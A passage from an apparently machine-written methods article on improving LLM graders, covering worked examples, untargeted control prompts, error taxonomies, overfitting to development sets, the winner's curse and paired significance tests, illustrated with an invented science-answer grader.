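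One possible reason is that a model that reasons before it answers benefits less from examples. In Thieffry and Martinc's tests, the first example per level raised the correlation with the correct levels by 0.080 for models asked for an immediate rating, but by only 0.016 for models trained to reason first. The difference was much smaller for kappa, where the gain with immediate rating was only about 1.3 times the gain with reasoning. So examples may still help a reasoning model place the boundaries between levels, even if it can already rank the texts. These averages are fairly noisy. When the researchers repeated one configuration on different hardware, 23% of the ratings changed and the correlation moved by 0.122.

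Examples can also change how a grader uses its scale without making it much better at telling good answers from bad ones. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had three open models score health advice in Indian languages. Adding examples increased the spread of the models' scores from 32% to 62% of the spread in human scores, but the correlation with human scores rose only from 0.08 to 0.12. Examples could similarly make a pass/fail grader pass more answers of every kind. In the invented example, the grader would then reject fewer correct paraphrases but pass more wrong answers, so the evaluator has to check both error rates.

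None of these experiments directly tests corrected failures as examples for a current reasoning model. Omar and colleagues used random examples, and Thieffry and Martinc gave every model examples from the same pool. An example that targets a known mistake could help more than a random one, but could have little effect on a model that makes few systematic mistakes.

### Whether the written reasoning drives the verdict

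Reasoning in an example could help because the grader imitates the steps and reaches a better verdict, but the marked answers alone might also change the verdicts. Cohn and colleagues call this an open question.

Adding reasoning to the same examples changed the kappa in all eleven rows of their table, raising it in six and lowering it in five. But it also made GPT-4 write out its own reasoning, so the comparison can't show whether the scores changed because of the reasoning in the prompt or the reasoning GPT-4 wrote.

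Graders sometimes reach a verdict that contradicts their reasoning. In one of the CoTAL tasks, GPT-4 quoted a pupil's correct statement and the rule that allowed it, then marked the statement incorrect. Dussert's small judges sometimes described a violation, then marked the reply compliant. A verdict can also be wrong when the reasoning supports it. Mistral 7B's reasons clearly supported its scores 93% of the time, but on yes-or-no questions with known answers it was right only 51.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

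A grader sometimes does better when it gives its verdict first. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports that a judge agreed more closely with human annotators when it gave its score before its explanation, and an explanation written afterward cannot have influenced the score. Thieffry and Martinc found that asking ordinary models for a written analysis before the rating lowered kappa by 0.027 on average. Models trained to reason gained 0.186 from reasoning first, so prompting a model to reason is evidently a poor substitute for that training.

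For the invented grader, the evaluator can test this by comparing two versions of the prompt. Both contain the two spoon answers with their verdicts, but only one includes the evidence and the rule. If both versions correct the same number of the other missed paraphrases and do equally well on the controls, the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy. The evaluator might still keep it to explain the standard to colleagues, but shouldn't treat the grader's imitation of it as proof that the grader applied the standard.

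### Why an example can no longer serve as a test case

Once a failed case and its correct verdict are in the prompt, the grader can mark that answer correctly by copying the verdict, even if the example doesn't help it grade other answers. If the case is still in the development set, the error will be counted as fixed.

The same applies to copies and near-copies, which are common among short answers. Thieffry and Martinc drew examples only from data they were not scoring at the time, and removed any example whose text matched the text being scored. The CoTAL team kept every answer that the scorers had discussed out of the test set, because those discussions had shaped the guidelines. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) divided 97 stories in advance, reserving 20% as a source of examples and checking the judge on the other 80%.

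Part of the improvement in Dussert's experiment may come from the judges copying answers in their prompts. The experiment used 25 examples and tested the judges on 44 cases from a collection of 49. If the examples came from that collection and stayed in the prompt throughout, at least 20 of the 44 test cases had their answers in the prompt.

In the invented example, the evaluator removes both spoon answers from the development set when adding them to the prompt. The evaluator replaces the failed case with another of the nine missed paraphrases, preferably one on a different topic. One student explained why a puddle disappears on a sunny day by writing "The sun makes the water float off into the air as a gas you can't see." A new control has almost the same wording: "The sun makes the water sink off into the ground where you can't see it."

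Testing on other topics matters because the worked example also explains the spoon question. If the grader improves only on spoon answers, it has probably learned the solution to that question rather than learned to accept everyday words. The evaluator therefore reruns all eight remaining paraphrases and counts the spoon answers separately. In this invented run, the grader now passes both remaining spoon answers and four of the six on other topics.

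There are only two cases of an ignored contradiction, so if one becomes an example, only one real case is left to test it on. For a category this small, the evaluator should try a rule first, which leaves both cases available for testing.

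## Whether targeting failures beats other ways of improving a grader

In the invented example, the new keyword rule corrected 12 of the 14 keyword errors, and the worked example corrected 6 of the 8 other missed paraphrases. But the edits also made the prompt longer and gave it more examples, which might have helped even if they hadn't targeted these errors. Comparing the new prompt with the old one therefore can't show whether the evaluator needed the taxonomy.

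### The untargeted control

The evaluator can find out by writing a second new prompt, with the same kind and amount of added text, but aimed at parts of the prompt that caused no errors:

| Invented example | Targeted prompt | Control prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added rule | The keyword rule | A rule of the same length about which spelling mistakes to ignore |
| Added examples | The answer about warmth leaving the fingers, and its near-twin | One right and one wrong answer that the grader already marks correctly |

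The grader then marks the same new answers with each prompt. If the control prompt does as well, the improvement came from the extra text, not from studying the errors. The same person should write both prompts, since a careless control would make targeting look better than it is.

The comparison takes a lot of answers, because the two prompts will give the same verdict on most of them. If they differ on 20 answers, the targeted prompt has to be right on at least 15 of them for its advantage to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

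### Edits that ignore the failures

The control will probably improve the grader too. Huynh and colleagues added background and three scored essays to their rubrics without targeting any particular grading error. GPT-4o's agreement with human raters rose on all 13 criteria they tested, by an average of about 0.05 in Kendall's tau, but for Llama 3.1 70B the average change was close to zero.

The way the grader received the criteria sometimes mattered more than their wording. In a second task, the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a reply had followed its instructions. When GPT-4o answered all the questions in one call, its agreement with human raters was 0.167, partly because it was heavily biased towards "yes". With a separate call for each question, agreement was 0.464. Adding examples to the separate calls made no clear difference, perhaps because the examples came from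 other instructions with other questions.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising result outside grading. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly revise a prompt after seeing its answers to training questions. In some runs, they gave it wrong reference answers. The resulting prompts did not do significantly worse on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic. The experiment could have missed a small or medium difference, but if the method learned from individual mistakes, the wrong answers should have made the prompts much worse.

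The researchers think the revisions mostly added general advice that doesn't depend on the right answers, such as to reason step by step. Asking the model to improve the prompt without showing it any questions helped on two of the three tasks. Feedback still worked better than this general request on the puzzles and the arithmetic.

One of their best prompts also shows how a false rule can raise a score. The puzzles ask which characters are telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer is "unknown". The prompt wrongly stated that the puzzles always have definite answers, but this stopped the model from giving up too early, which was a much more common mistake. Similarly, if 90% of a class's answers are right, telling a grader to "pass any answer you are unsure about" may raise its agreement with the experts without making it any better at reading answers.

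### Random clauses in *Agreement Without Alignment*

Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim ran an untargeted control on graders in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They wanted to know whether disagreement between LLM judges could reveal which parts of a rubric need rewriting, without any new human labels. The procedure was as follows:

1. A model split each rubric into separate clauses, 75 in all.
2. Five judges marked a development set clause by clause. They were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.
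3. For each quality the rubrics measured, such as a summary's coherence, a program picked the clauses on which pairs of judges disagreed most often. It took at most five, and never more than half.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each chosen clause once, after seeing the disputed items and the judges' reasons. It also received up to two pairs of examples, each with one item that all five judges had passed and one that all five had failed, if such items existed.

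For the control, the same model rewrote 23 clauses drawn at random from those the program had not picked, the same number as in the targeted version. The judges then used both rewritten rubrics and the original on new items from three collections with human labels: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chat replies (USR).

The table shows the effect of rewriting the disputed clauses. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters, measures agreement between judges. The measure of agreement with people differs between collections, so those figures can be compared only within a column.

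| Effect of rewriting disputed clauses | Summaries | Medical | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between judges, compared with the original rubric | +0.069 | −0.012 | +0.027 |
| Agreement between judges, compared with random clauses | +0.074 | +0.003 | +0.007 |
| Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric | −0.007 | −0.023 | +0.005 |
| Agreement with people, compared with random clauses | −0.022 | −0.007 | −0.012 |

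On the summaries, targeting clearly made the judges more consistent with one another, while rewriting random clauses did not. But targeting did not detectably bring the judges closer to the experts. The change was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible. None of the changes in the other two collections was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On the medical conversations, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items, so even a real effect would have been hard to detect.

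In all three collections, the judges agreed slightly more with people after the random edits than after the targeted ones. Each difference could be due to chance. The random edits may also have had an advantage, because 16 of their 23 clauses came with examples, compared with 12 of the targeted ones. Judges are less likely to be unanimous about a disputed clause, so such clauses had fewer suitable examples.

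Han and Kim suggest that the model which rewrote a disputed clause could not know which reading the human annotators had in mind, so it could choose one that all the judges followed but the annotators did not share. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the annotators' original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

This experiment tests disagreement between judges as a cheaper substitute for an error taxonomy. A taxonomy starts from verdicts that experts have rejected, so the evaluator knows where the grader went wrong and what the right verdict was. Disagreement shows neither, and it misses every mistake that the judges share. For example, if all five judges passed the invented answer "Metal is a good conductor, so the cold goes into your hand", there would be no disagreement to flag the false second clause.

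A preliminary check in the same study found a mistake of this kind. One medical criterion is met only if a reply does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it as met for a reply that did nothing but ask for more information, so a panel of the two would have reached the wrong verdict. Haiku's explanation even included the correct conclusion that the reply should fail.

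No published experiment appears to have run the random-clause control with errors that human experts identified.

### Where showing a failure helped

The closest evidence comes from models that answer questions. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, revise its own instructions after seeing one randomly chosen failure and the correct answer. One version of the experiment planted faults in the instructions, such as a rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten, and the other did not.

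| He's first experiment | Planted faults | No planted faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The revision fixed the failure shown | 61% | 52% |
| The revision fixed other failures | 24% | 27% |
| Average change in score | +5.4 points | −19.0 points |
| Average change in score when the model saw no failure | −12.4 points | −35.4 points |

Seeing a failure led to better revisions in both versions, although the last row rests on only seven revisions. With planted faults, the revisions also helped with other failures in the same category. Without them, the model tended to fix the question it saw and break many others, often by rewriting the line that controlled the length and format of its answers. In a later experiment, He prevented the model from changing that line, and most of the damage disappeared. Eight rounds of revision then added 13 to 15 points on new questions when there was a planted fault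 to remove, and almost nothing otherwise.

In another of He's experiments, a model answered questions about a shop's database by writing short programs, and failures within each type of question tended to share a cause. A different failure of the same type was as useful for fixing a given failure as that failure itself, while a failure of another type was much less useful. One case could therefore represent its category here, although He had planted some of the bugs and, in half of the trials, told the model which piece of code to edit.

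Seeing a failure doesn't necessarily reveal its cause, however. Another planted rule told the model to write numbers as words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". He showed it 12 such failures, one per revision, and none of the revisions fixed the problem. In six cases, the model wrongly concluded that it had not followed the rule, and two revisions stated the rule more firmly. A person sorting these errors by cause would probably have spotted the bad rule after two or three.

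Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested targeting more directly with *SEPO*, which divides a prompt into numbered steps. One model call identifies the step that caused a set of errors, and a second call rewrites that step. Giving SEPO randomly chosen errors cut the net gain by about two thirds, and rewriting a random step turned the gain into a loss. The tasks were again questions with known answers, and small models answered them.

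### RAND's comparison of five grading methods

An evaluator could also skip the errors and improve the prompt by some general technique. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of setting up a grader:

- A single prompt contained the experts' rubric as written.
- In metaprompting, a model rewrote the rubric to be more detailed and structured.
- In the list-of-items method, the grader checked each required item in a separate call, and a program added up the results.
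- In criteria decomposition, a model split the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- DSPy, a program for automatic prompt optimization, searched for the instructions and examples that gave the lowest error on a set of practice answers.

They tested these on school essays (PERSUADE), replies to harmful requests (HarmBench), open-ended biology answers (BioTAQ) and records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The table shows the grader's typical distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scale, averaged over five models.

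| Average error | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items | Decomposition | DSPy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays | 12.9% | 13.5% | – | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| Harmful requests | 11.9% | 45.4% | – | 25.7% | 20.5% |
| Biology answers | 16.8% | 18.2% | 14.6% | – | 21.5% |
| DNA orders | 5.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | – | 19.0% |

The plain rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, checking items one at a time helped the weaker models, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly worse. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and advise against metaprompting and DSPy unless there is evidence that they help on the task at hand.

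They suggest that metaprompting added noise and that DSPy overfitted to its practice answers. GPT-4.1 wrote each of these practice answers to deserve a particular score, a second model checked the score, and an expert looked over the results. Real answers probably go wrong in other ways. Some prompts may also have broken the grader. On the DNA orders, four models had exactly the same error with DSPy, 18.8%, which suggests they were all giving nearly every record the same score.

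The comparison is good evidence against elaborate prompts but weak evidence for or against taxonomies, because no method in it started from the grader's real mistakes. The headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points for the single rubric came from using stronger models, since the stronger and weaker models used the same rubric. On the harmful requests, for instance, GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8%, while Prometheus, an older model trained specially for grading, had 34.6%.

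### The same strict instruction on two exams

Evaluators who find a grader too generous often just tell it to be strict. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* found that such an instruction made 14 of 17 open-weights models too inaccurate to use on a computer vision exam, one of two exams in the study. Two people graded every student on both exams.

On the other exam, in machine learning, the same instruction made ten models worse and seven better. Most models had been marking that exam too generously, so the added harshness partly cancelled their error. The more generous a model had been, the more the instruction tended to help (the correlation between its original bias and the change in its error was −0.73). The researchers warn against using this to calibrate a grader, since wording that helps on one exam can ruin the marks on another.

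A count of false passes and false fails would have shown which models were too generous, but not why. A general instruction to be strict also lowers marks that were already right. For the invented grader, such an instruction might fix some of the 23 false passes, but it would probably add to the 13 false fails.

The strict instruction worsened the commercial models' grading much less. GPT-5.5's average error on the computer vision exam rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks, and the instruction made no commercial model unusable on either exam.

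### When to fine-tune or use a stronger model

The same researchers then fine-tuned the open models to improve their grading, which means they trained the models further on examples of the task. They used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained five models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 answers and the marks human graders gave them. The table shows the models' average error on students whose answers were not in the training data.

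| Average error in marks | Computer vision (out of 35) | Machine learning (out of about 65) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 5.54 | 7.95 |
| Trained on the other exam only | 3.57 | 5.36 |
| Trained on the same exam only | 1.90 | 3.54 |
| Trained on both exams | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| *Gap between the two human graders* | *2.83* | *5.19* |

The last row is not quite a fair comparison, because the models' error is measured against the average of two graders, which is less noisy than either one. In a test that allows for this, the models trained on both exams were still more consistent with the human graders than the humans were with each other in nine of ten cases, and equally consistent in the tenth. After fine-tuning, harsh instructions changed these models' average error by at most 0.32 marks, whereas before training the strict instruction had raised one model's error from 4.06 to 23.81.

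Fine-tuning achieved this result without anyone diagnosing errors, but it needs far more labels than a taxonomy does. The smaller exam supplied about 1,500 training examples, nearly four times the 400 answers in the invented example, and the study doesn't show how well the models would have done with fewer. A fine-tuned model also learns any mistakes in the labels, and it gives the evaluator no written rule to check with a teacher. If the standard changes, someone may have to relabel the data and retrain the model. Fine-tuning therefore suits an exam or safety test that runs repeatedly under a settled rubric, particularly if confidential answers have to stay on the evaluator's own computers.

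A stronger model is the easier remedy to try, because an evaluator can run it on the labelled answers with the same prompt before reading any errors. With a neutral prompt and no training, Gemini 3 Flash had an average error of 1.64 marks on the computer vision exam. This was slightly lower than the average of the fine-tuned models, though the fine-tuned models were tested on only a fifth of the students. If most of the errors disappear with the stronger model, the weaker model's ability was the problem. Any errors that remain are more likely to come from something missing from the prompt, such as a local marking convention, which even a stronger model can't work out for itself.

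### The case for and against a taxonomy

The case against targeting failures is that building a taxonomy takes skilled labour, and nobody has shown that this labour improves a grader more than easier changes do. Giving the grader background and a few representative examples can raise its agreement with people. Switching to a better model can remove more errors than any edit in these studies. The only grader study to use randomly chosen clauses as a control found that choosing them carefully did not improve agreement with people. Even in problem solving, where Singh and colleagues tested a taxonomy directly, replacing it with random failures reduced accuracy only slightly.

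A defender of targeting failures can reply that most of this evidence doesn't test that approach. Han and Kim's judges received no human labels, and RAND's optimizer received no real mistakes. He's experiments did use real failures, and revisions helped mainly when many of those failures had the same fixable cause. An evaluator has to sort a grader's errors to find out whether they do. General edits can also push a grader in the wrong direction, as the strict instruction showed, and an evaluator who has looked at the errors is less likely to make that mistake.

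Sorting failures is also useful when the prompt shouldn't be changed. It can show that the labels are wrong, that the grader lacks evidence, or that a program should do the addition. A random edit that raised agreement by the same amount wouldn't reveal these problems.

The value of a taxonomy therefore depends on which errors remain after the easier remedies. For the invented grader, the evaluator should first try a stronger model and a few ordinary marked answers. If 30 errors remain and a dozen are still keyword errors, one good rule could remove more than a third of the total, so sorting them is clearly worth the effort. If eight remain, all different, a taxonomy would do little more than list them, and the evaluator would do better to have a person check the doubtful answers.

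## Overfitting to the development set and how to guard against it

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example edits the prompt until the grader marks all six development cases correctly. That score is very weak evidence that the grader will mark new answers correctly, and scores on other labelled cases can mislead too. A gain may not carry over to new answers because the evaluator collected errors that would have disappeared without a prompt change, chose the one of several prompts that scored best by chance, or wrote rules that fit only the cases at hand.

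### Errors that disappear without an edit

If a grader misgrades each of 20 answers on half of its runs, it will misgrade about 10 of them on any single run. On the next run, with the same prompt, it will grade about 5 of those 10 correctly. If the evaluator edited the prompt between the two runs, the edit will seem to have fixed half of the errors even if the grader is no more accurate.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The invented evaluator guarded against it by running the grader twelve times and keeping only the answers the grader got wrong at least ten times. If the grader gets an answer wrong half the time and happened to do so on the first run, that answer has only about a 3% chance of being kept.

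In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of smaller models. Rerunning an unchanged prompt changed the result on only one of 42 instruction-following tasks, while editing the prompt changed ten, so most of those ten changes were probably due to the edit. An evaluator can make the same check by running the old prompt as often as the new one, on the same answers, and counting only the errors that the new prompt fixes and the old one doesn't.

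### The luckiest of ten prompts

Suppose the evaluator writes ten versions of the prompt, all with a true accuracy of 88%, and scores each on a selection set of 60 answers. The standard error of each score is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 60), or about 4.2 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winning prompt appears about 6 points better than it is.

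An excess of six points is close to the worst case, because versions of one prompt tend to fail on the same answers. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the excess is about 3 points. This inflation is known as the winner's curse, and Fang and colleagues give it as the reason for a separate test set.

If the versions do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real:

real share of the lead = spread² / (spread² + error²)

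The real share of the top-scoring prompt version's lead is, on average, spread² / (spread² + error²), where the spread is the standard deviation of the versions' true accuracies and the error is the typical error of a score. With a spread of 2 points and an error of 4.2, that share is 4 / (4 + 17.6), or less than a fifth. The highest-scoring of ten versions would lead the average version by about 7 points, but only about 1.3 of those points would reflect better true accuracy.

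*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested this model of selection on small language models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks included sorting questions by topic and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of cases. The table shows how far the gain measured on those cases exceeded the gain on 600 other cases.

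| Cases used for choosing | Excess after a rewrite accepted in round 1 | Excess after 11–20 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 9.1 points | 13.6 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 7.2 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.7 points |

More cases made the scores more trustworthy but improved the final instructions only for sorting questions, not for mathematics. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite didn't help over whole runs. One reason may be that, after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% improved on the instructions they were meant to replace. An evaluator who reads the errors and knows the subject may write improvements more often than these small models did.

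A small development set can also hide a real difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim both got 16 of 24 development cases right. On 120 new cases, their scores differed by 8.3 points.

### Rules that memorize a case

In the invented development case for keyword errors, a student writes that heat flows from the spoon into the hand. An evaluator might add the rule "Fail any answer that says heat flows from the spoon into the hand." This fixes the case and perhaps a few other answers about the spoon. But if a later question asks why a metal spoon left in hot soup burns your fingers, the rule will make the grader fail every correct answer.

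Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, suggests asking whether a rule would still be correct if someone replaced every case in the development set. A rule can pass this test even if it contains specific numbers. For example, a limit on contract length may come from a professional standard, or the editor may have inferred it from three cases that happened to fail. The wording could be identical, so the evaluator has to know where the rule came from.

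Mitra and Mahmud measured how much a prompt's test score rises when the test questions are used to improve it. They had GPT-5 revise a prompt for deciding whether courtroom evidence is hearsay, which originally got 44 of 64 test questions right. The revised prompt got 47 right when GPT-5 had not seen those questions, and 61 when GPT-5 had received them as feedback.

A simple search can find copied text. Wahi has an LLM reviewer reject any edit that copies about ten or more consecutive words from a training case, or that includes an identifier found in only one case. This rule misses paraphrases, and ten words is too long a limit for short answers, such as the invented six-word answer "It fizzed and there were bubbles".

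Repeated editing doesn't always lead to memorization. Melcer and colleagues had an automatic optimizer make ten passes over the same 30 training questions, and accuracy on them was about the same after the last pass as after the first. That fits their view that such revisions mostly add general advice. But the winner's curse can still inflate the score of a prompt that contains only general advice.

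### How much of the gain survives

*From Tool to Teammate* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on a task close to grading. GPT-5.2 labelled conversations between university students and an AI mathematics tutor for what the student wanted, the type of topic and how the student responded to hints. Three coding agents, working independently for about ten rounds each, improved its prompt by studying its disagreements with human labels on 80 conversations.

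The researchers then used four-fold cross-validation. They divided the 80 conversations into four groups of 20, had the agents develop a prompt on three groups, and tested it on the fourth. They repeated this until each group had been the test group once.

| Agent | Kappa before editing | Kappa on the 80 tuning conversations | Average kappa on held-out groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | about 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
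| Claude Code | about 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Gemini | about 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

About a third of Codex's apparent gain remained on the held-out conversations, but only a tenth of Gemini's did. Even those gains are uncertain, because Codex's kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 across the four groups. The researchers didn't record which prompt version they selected in each fold, so nobody can check whether the held-out conversations influenced the choice.

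The tuned scores exceeded the two human coders' agreement with each other (0.89). This can be a warning sign of overfitting, although a model could legitimately match the coders' final, agreed labels better than the coders match each other.

Some of what the agents learned probably applies beyond the conversations they studied. All three concluded that a student who says "I don't know" is still engaged, a rule the coders had been applying although the original instructions didn't mention it. But the agents all studied the same 80 conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had found the rule in different data.

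Wahi reports a larger gap from a smaller tuning set. A judge of code quality matched the reference scores for 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, the judge matched only about 41% of the other 39. Senior engineers scored the 15, while a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest, so part of the drop may come from the change in labelling method.

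The gap isn't always so large. Across 17 rewritten prompts in Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the cases used for tuning and 5.2 points on the test cases. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), a study of hospital discharge summaries, found that different prompts agreed with one another about as well on 150 new notes as on the 150 used to refine them. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, however, because prompts can agree on the same mistakes.

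At the other extreme, *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts optimized on 30 examples scored 34.0% on new questions, while the unedited prompt scored 62.4%. The paper attributes this to overfitting. A drop that large could also have happened because the new prompts broke the answer format, as they did in some of He's experiments.

### What each guard catches

No single guard covers every kind of overfitting:

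| Guard | What it catches | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen siblings from each category | A rule that fits only the development case | Harm to answers that were already right |
| Control cases | New mistakes on similar answers | Harm to other kinds of answers |
| Repeated runs | Repairs that are only random variation | Mistakes that recur on every run |
| Selection set | A version that does worse on ordinary answers | The winner's own inflated score |
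| Cross-validation | A way of editing whose gains don't carry over | Faults in the final prompt, which it doesn't test |
| Test set opened once | A gain that exists only on the tuning cases | Faults that affect every set, such as a bug in the scoring program |
| Length limit | A pile of narrow rules | A single short rule that memorizes a case |
| Stopping early | Harm from unnecessary edits | Improvements that later edits would have made |

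Siblings are unseen only if the evaluator hasn't read them. In the invented example, the evaluator read all 36 errors to build the taxonomy, so unseen siblings have to come from a later batch. An evaluator can also set aside a few errors from each large category before writing that category's definition.

Cross-validation suits automatic prompt editors better than people. A coding agent can start each fold with no memory of the others, but a person who has read the errors in one fold can't forget them before editing the prompt for the next. A team could give each fold to a different person, though that multiplies the work.

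Control cases show harm that an overall score hides. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's tests, a new prompt fixed the answers to seven hearsay questions and broke six others, for a net gain of one. They then told GPT-5 which answers its previous edit had fixed and broken. The number of training answers that switched between right and wrong fell from 5.2 to 3.1 per round, but test accuracy dropped by more than 5 points with or without this information. Giving GPT-5 this information therefore doesn't replace checking the finished prompt on new cases.

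Automatic optimizers tend to make prompts longer, which length limits can restrain. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow as they collect narrow instructions tied to particular examples. Such prompts may still do well on new cases from the same source but fail on harder or slightly different ones. Wahi's system allows at most two edited instructions and one new example per round. For the invented grader, a simple limit would be one rule or one pair of examples per category. If a rule failed, the evaluator would rewrite it instead of adding another.

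A test set can't catch a fault that also affects the test. In one of Wahi's early experiments, an optimizer replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving readable scores, and the scoring program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 each time. Because 3 was close to the typical human score, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt. New cases would have produced the same false improvement. Catching this kind of fault requires reading some of the grader's output and counting how often the program failed to find a score.

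### When to stop editing

Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, stopped after one round of rubric revision. In their bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana, teaching assistants graded 670 written answers to 36 questions. The team compared these grades with GPT-4o's, reworded rubrics where the model's grades differed systematically, and reran the model to check whether the errors were gone. One round usually fixed most of the systematic errors, and the team expected further rounds to overfit the rubrics to GPT-4o and to those answers.

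They don't report what a second round would have done, so stopping after one was a judgment call. Their accuracy figures of roughly 85% to 90% for most models come from the same 670 answers, so they may be slightly too high. Several models that played no part in the revisions did about as well as GPT-4o, which suggests the rubrics hadn't become specific to one model.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, revised a judge's prompt about 50 times. The judge rated short moral reflections that a model had written about passages of training text, and its kappa with human reviewers rose from 0.37 to 0.55, with peaks up to 0.62. But kappa could vary by about 0.13 between runs of the same prompt. If that corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.05 and the scores are independent, the best of 50 equally good prompts would look about 0.11 better than it is.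 A peak of 0.62 is therefore weak evidence that a version is better than one at 0.55.

Minder and colleagues allowed for this by testing one edit at a time and not revising the prompt in response to small changes in kappa. They also rejected edits that led the grader to the right score for the wrong reason.

Editing a prompt for too long can lower its score even on the tuning cases. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Codex's kappa peaked at its seventh version and had fallen from 0.93 to 0.91 by the tenth. The decline was larger for labels of how students responded to hints, from 0.83 to 0.75. An evaluator should save every version and not assume that the last is the best. A sensible point to stop is when no remaining error category is large enough to justify the risk of adding a rule, or when two edits in a row bring no gain larger than the variation between runs.

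### Comparing two prompts on the same answers

When two prompts grade the same answers, only the answers that exactly one prompt grades correctly show which prompt is better. McNemar's test uses just those answers. If the prompts are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that graded such an answer correctly.

Comparing two prompts on a small development set is nearly useless when they differ on only a few answers. If they differ on five and the new prompt is right on all five, the result is still not significant at the usual 5% level, because two equally good prompts would produce a split this one-sided 6.25% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compared a model with human raters on sets of at most eight recordings. In some sets, every disagreement favoured the same side, but there were too few disagreements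 for the result to be significant.

The same calculation weakens one of Wahi's conclusions. Four rounds of changes to the code-quality judge's instructions brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised matches from 23 to 28 out of 54. Wahi concludes that constraining the output's form works better than changing the rubric. But a net gain of five can't reach the 5% significance level in an exact McNemar test, even if no earlier matches were lost. The change may well have helped, though, because the judge's average error also fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

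To plan a comparison, an evaluator can estimate how many answers it needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the 5% level, the approximate formula is:

answers needed = 7.85 × (share of answers on which one prompt is right and the other wrong − gain²) / gain²

Suppose an evaluator expects a new prompt to correct 6% of verdicts and break 2%. The prompts would then differ on 8% of answers, with a net gain of 4 percentage points, so comparing them on the same answers would require 7.85 × (0.08 − 0.0016) / 0.0016, or about 385 answers. If each prompt were tested on a separate batch, the comparison would require about 880 answers per prompt. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a similar advantage on a public leaderboard of language models, where the paired formula required a median of 2.15 times fewer questions.

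With the same rates of repair and damage, typical results for different sample sizes would be:

| Answers (invented) | Repaired | Broken | Probability of a result this uneven by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 4 | 1 | 38% |
| 200 | 12 | 4 | 8% |
| 400 | 24 | 8 | 0.7% |

A selection set of 60 can therefore reveal serious harm but can't reliably rank similar prompts, which is another reason to write only a few versions. Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that two prompts are equally good. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two methods on 200 questions about videos. Each was right on about half of the 35 questions where they differed, but the comparison would often have missed a true difference of less than 8.3 points.

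These calculations treat the answers as independent. If 400 answers come from ten questions, a rule that helps with one question may correct many grades at once and make the evidence look stronger than it is. Kotawala found that grouping questions by subject raised the number of unresolved rankings on another leaderboard from four to six out of nine. An evaluator can account for this dependence with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the prompts each time. The bootstrap also works for kappa, which McNemar's test doesn't cover.

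In the invented example, the evaluator chooses a final prompt and opens a test set of 400 new answers, of which experts pass 240 and fail 160:

| Invented test set | Old prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdicts | 350 (87.5%) | 366 (91.5%) |
| False passes | 34 | 18 |
| False fails | 16 | 16 |

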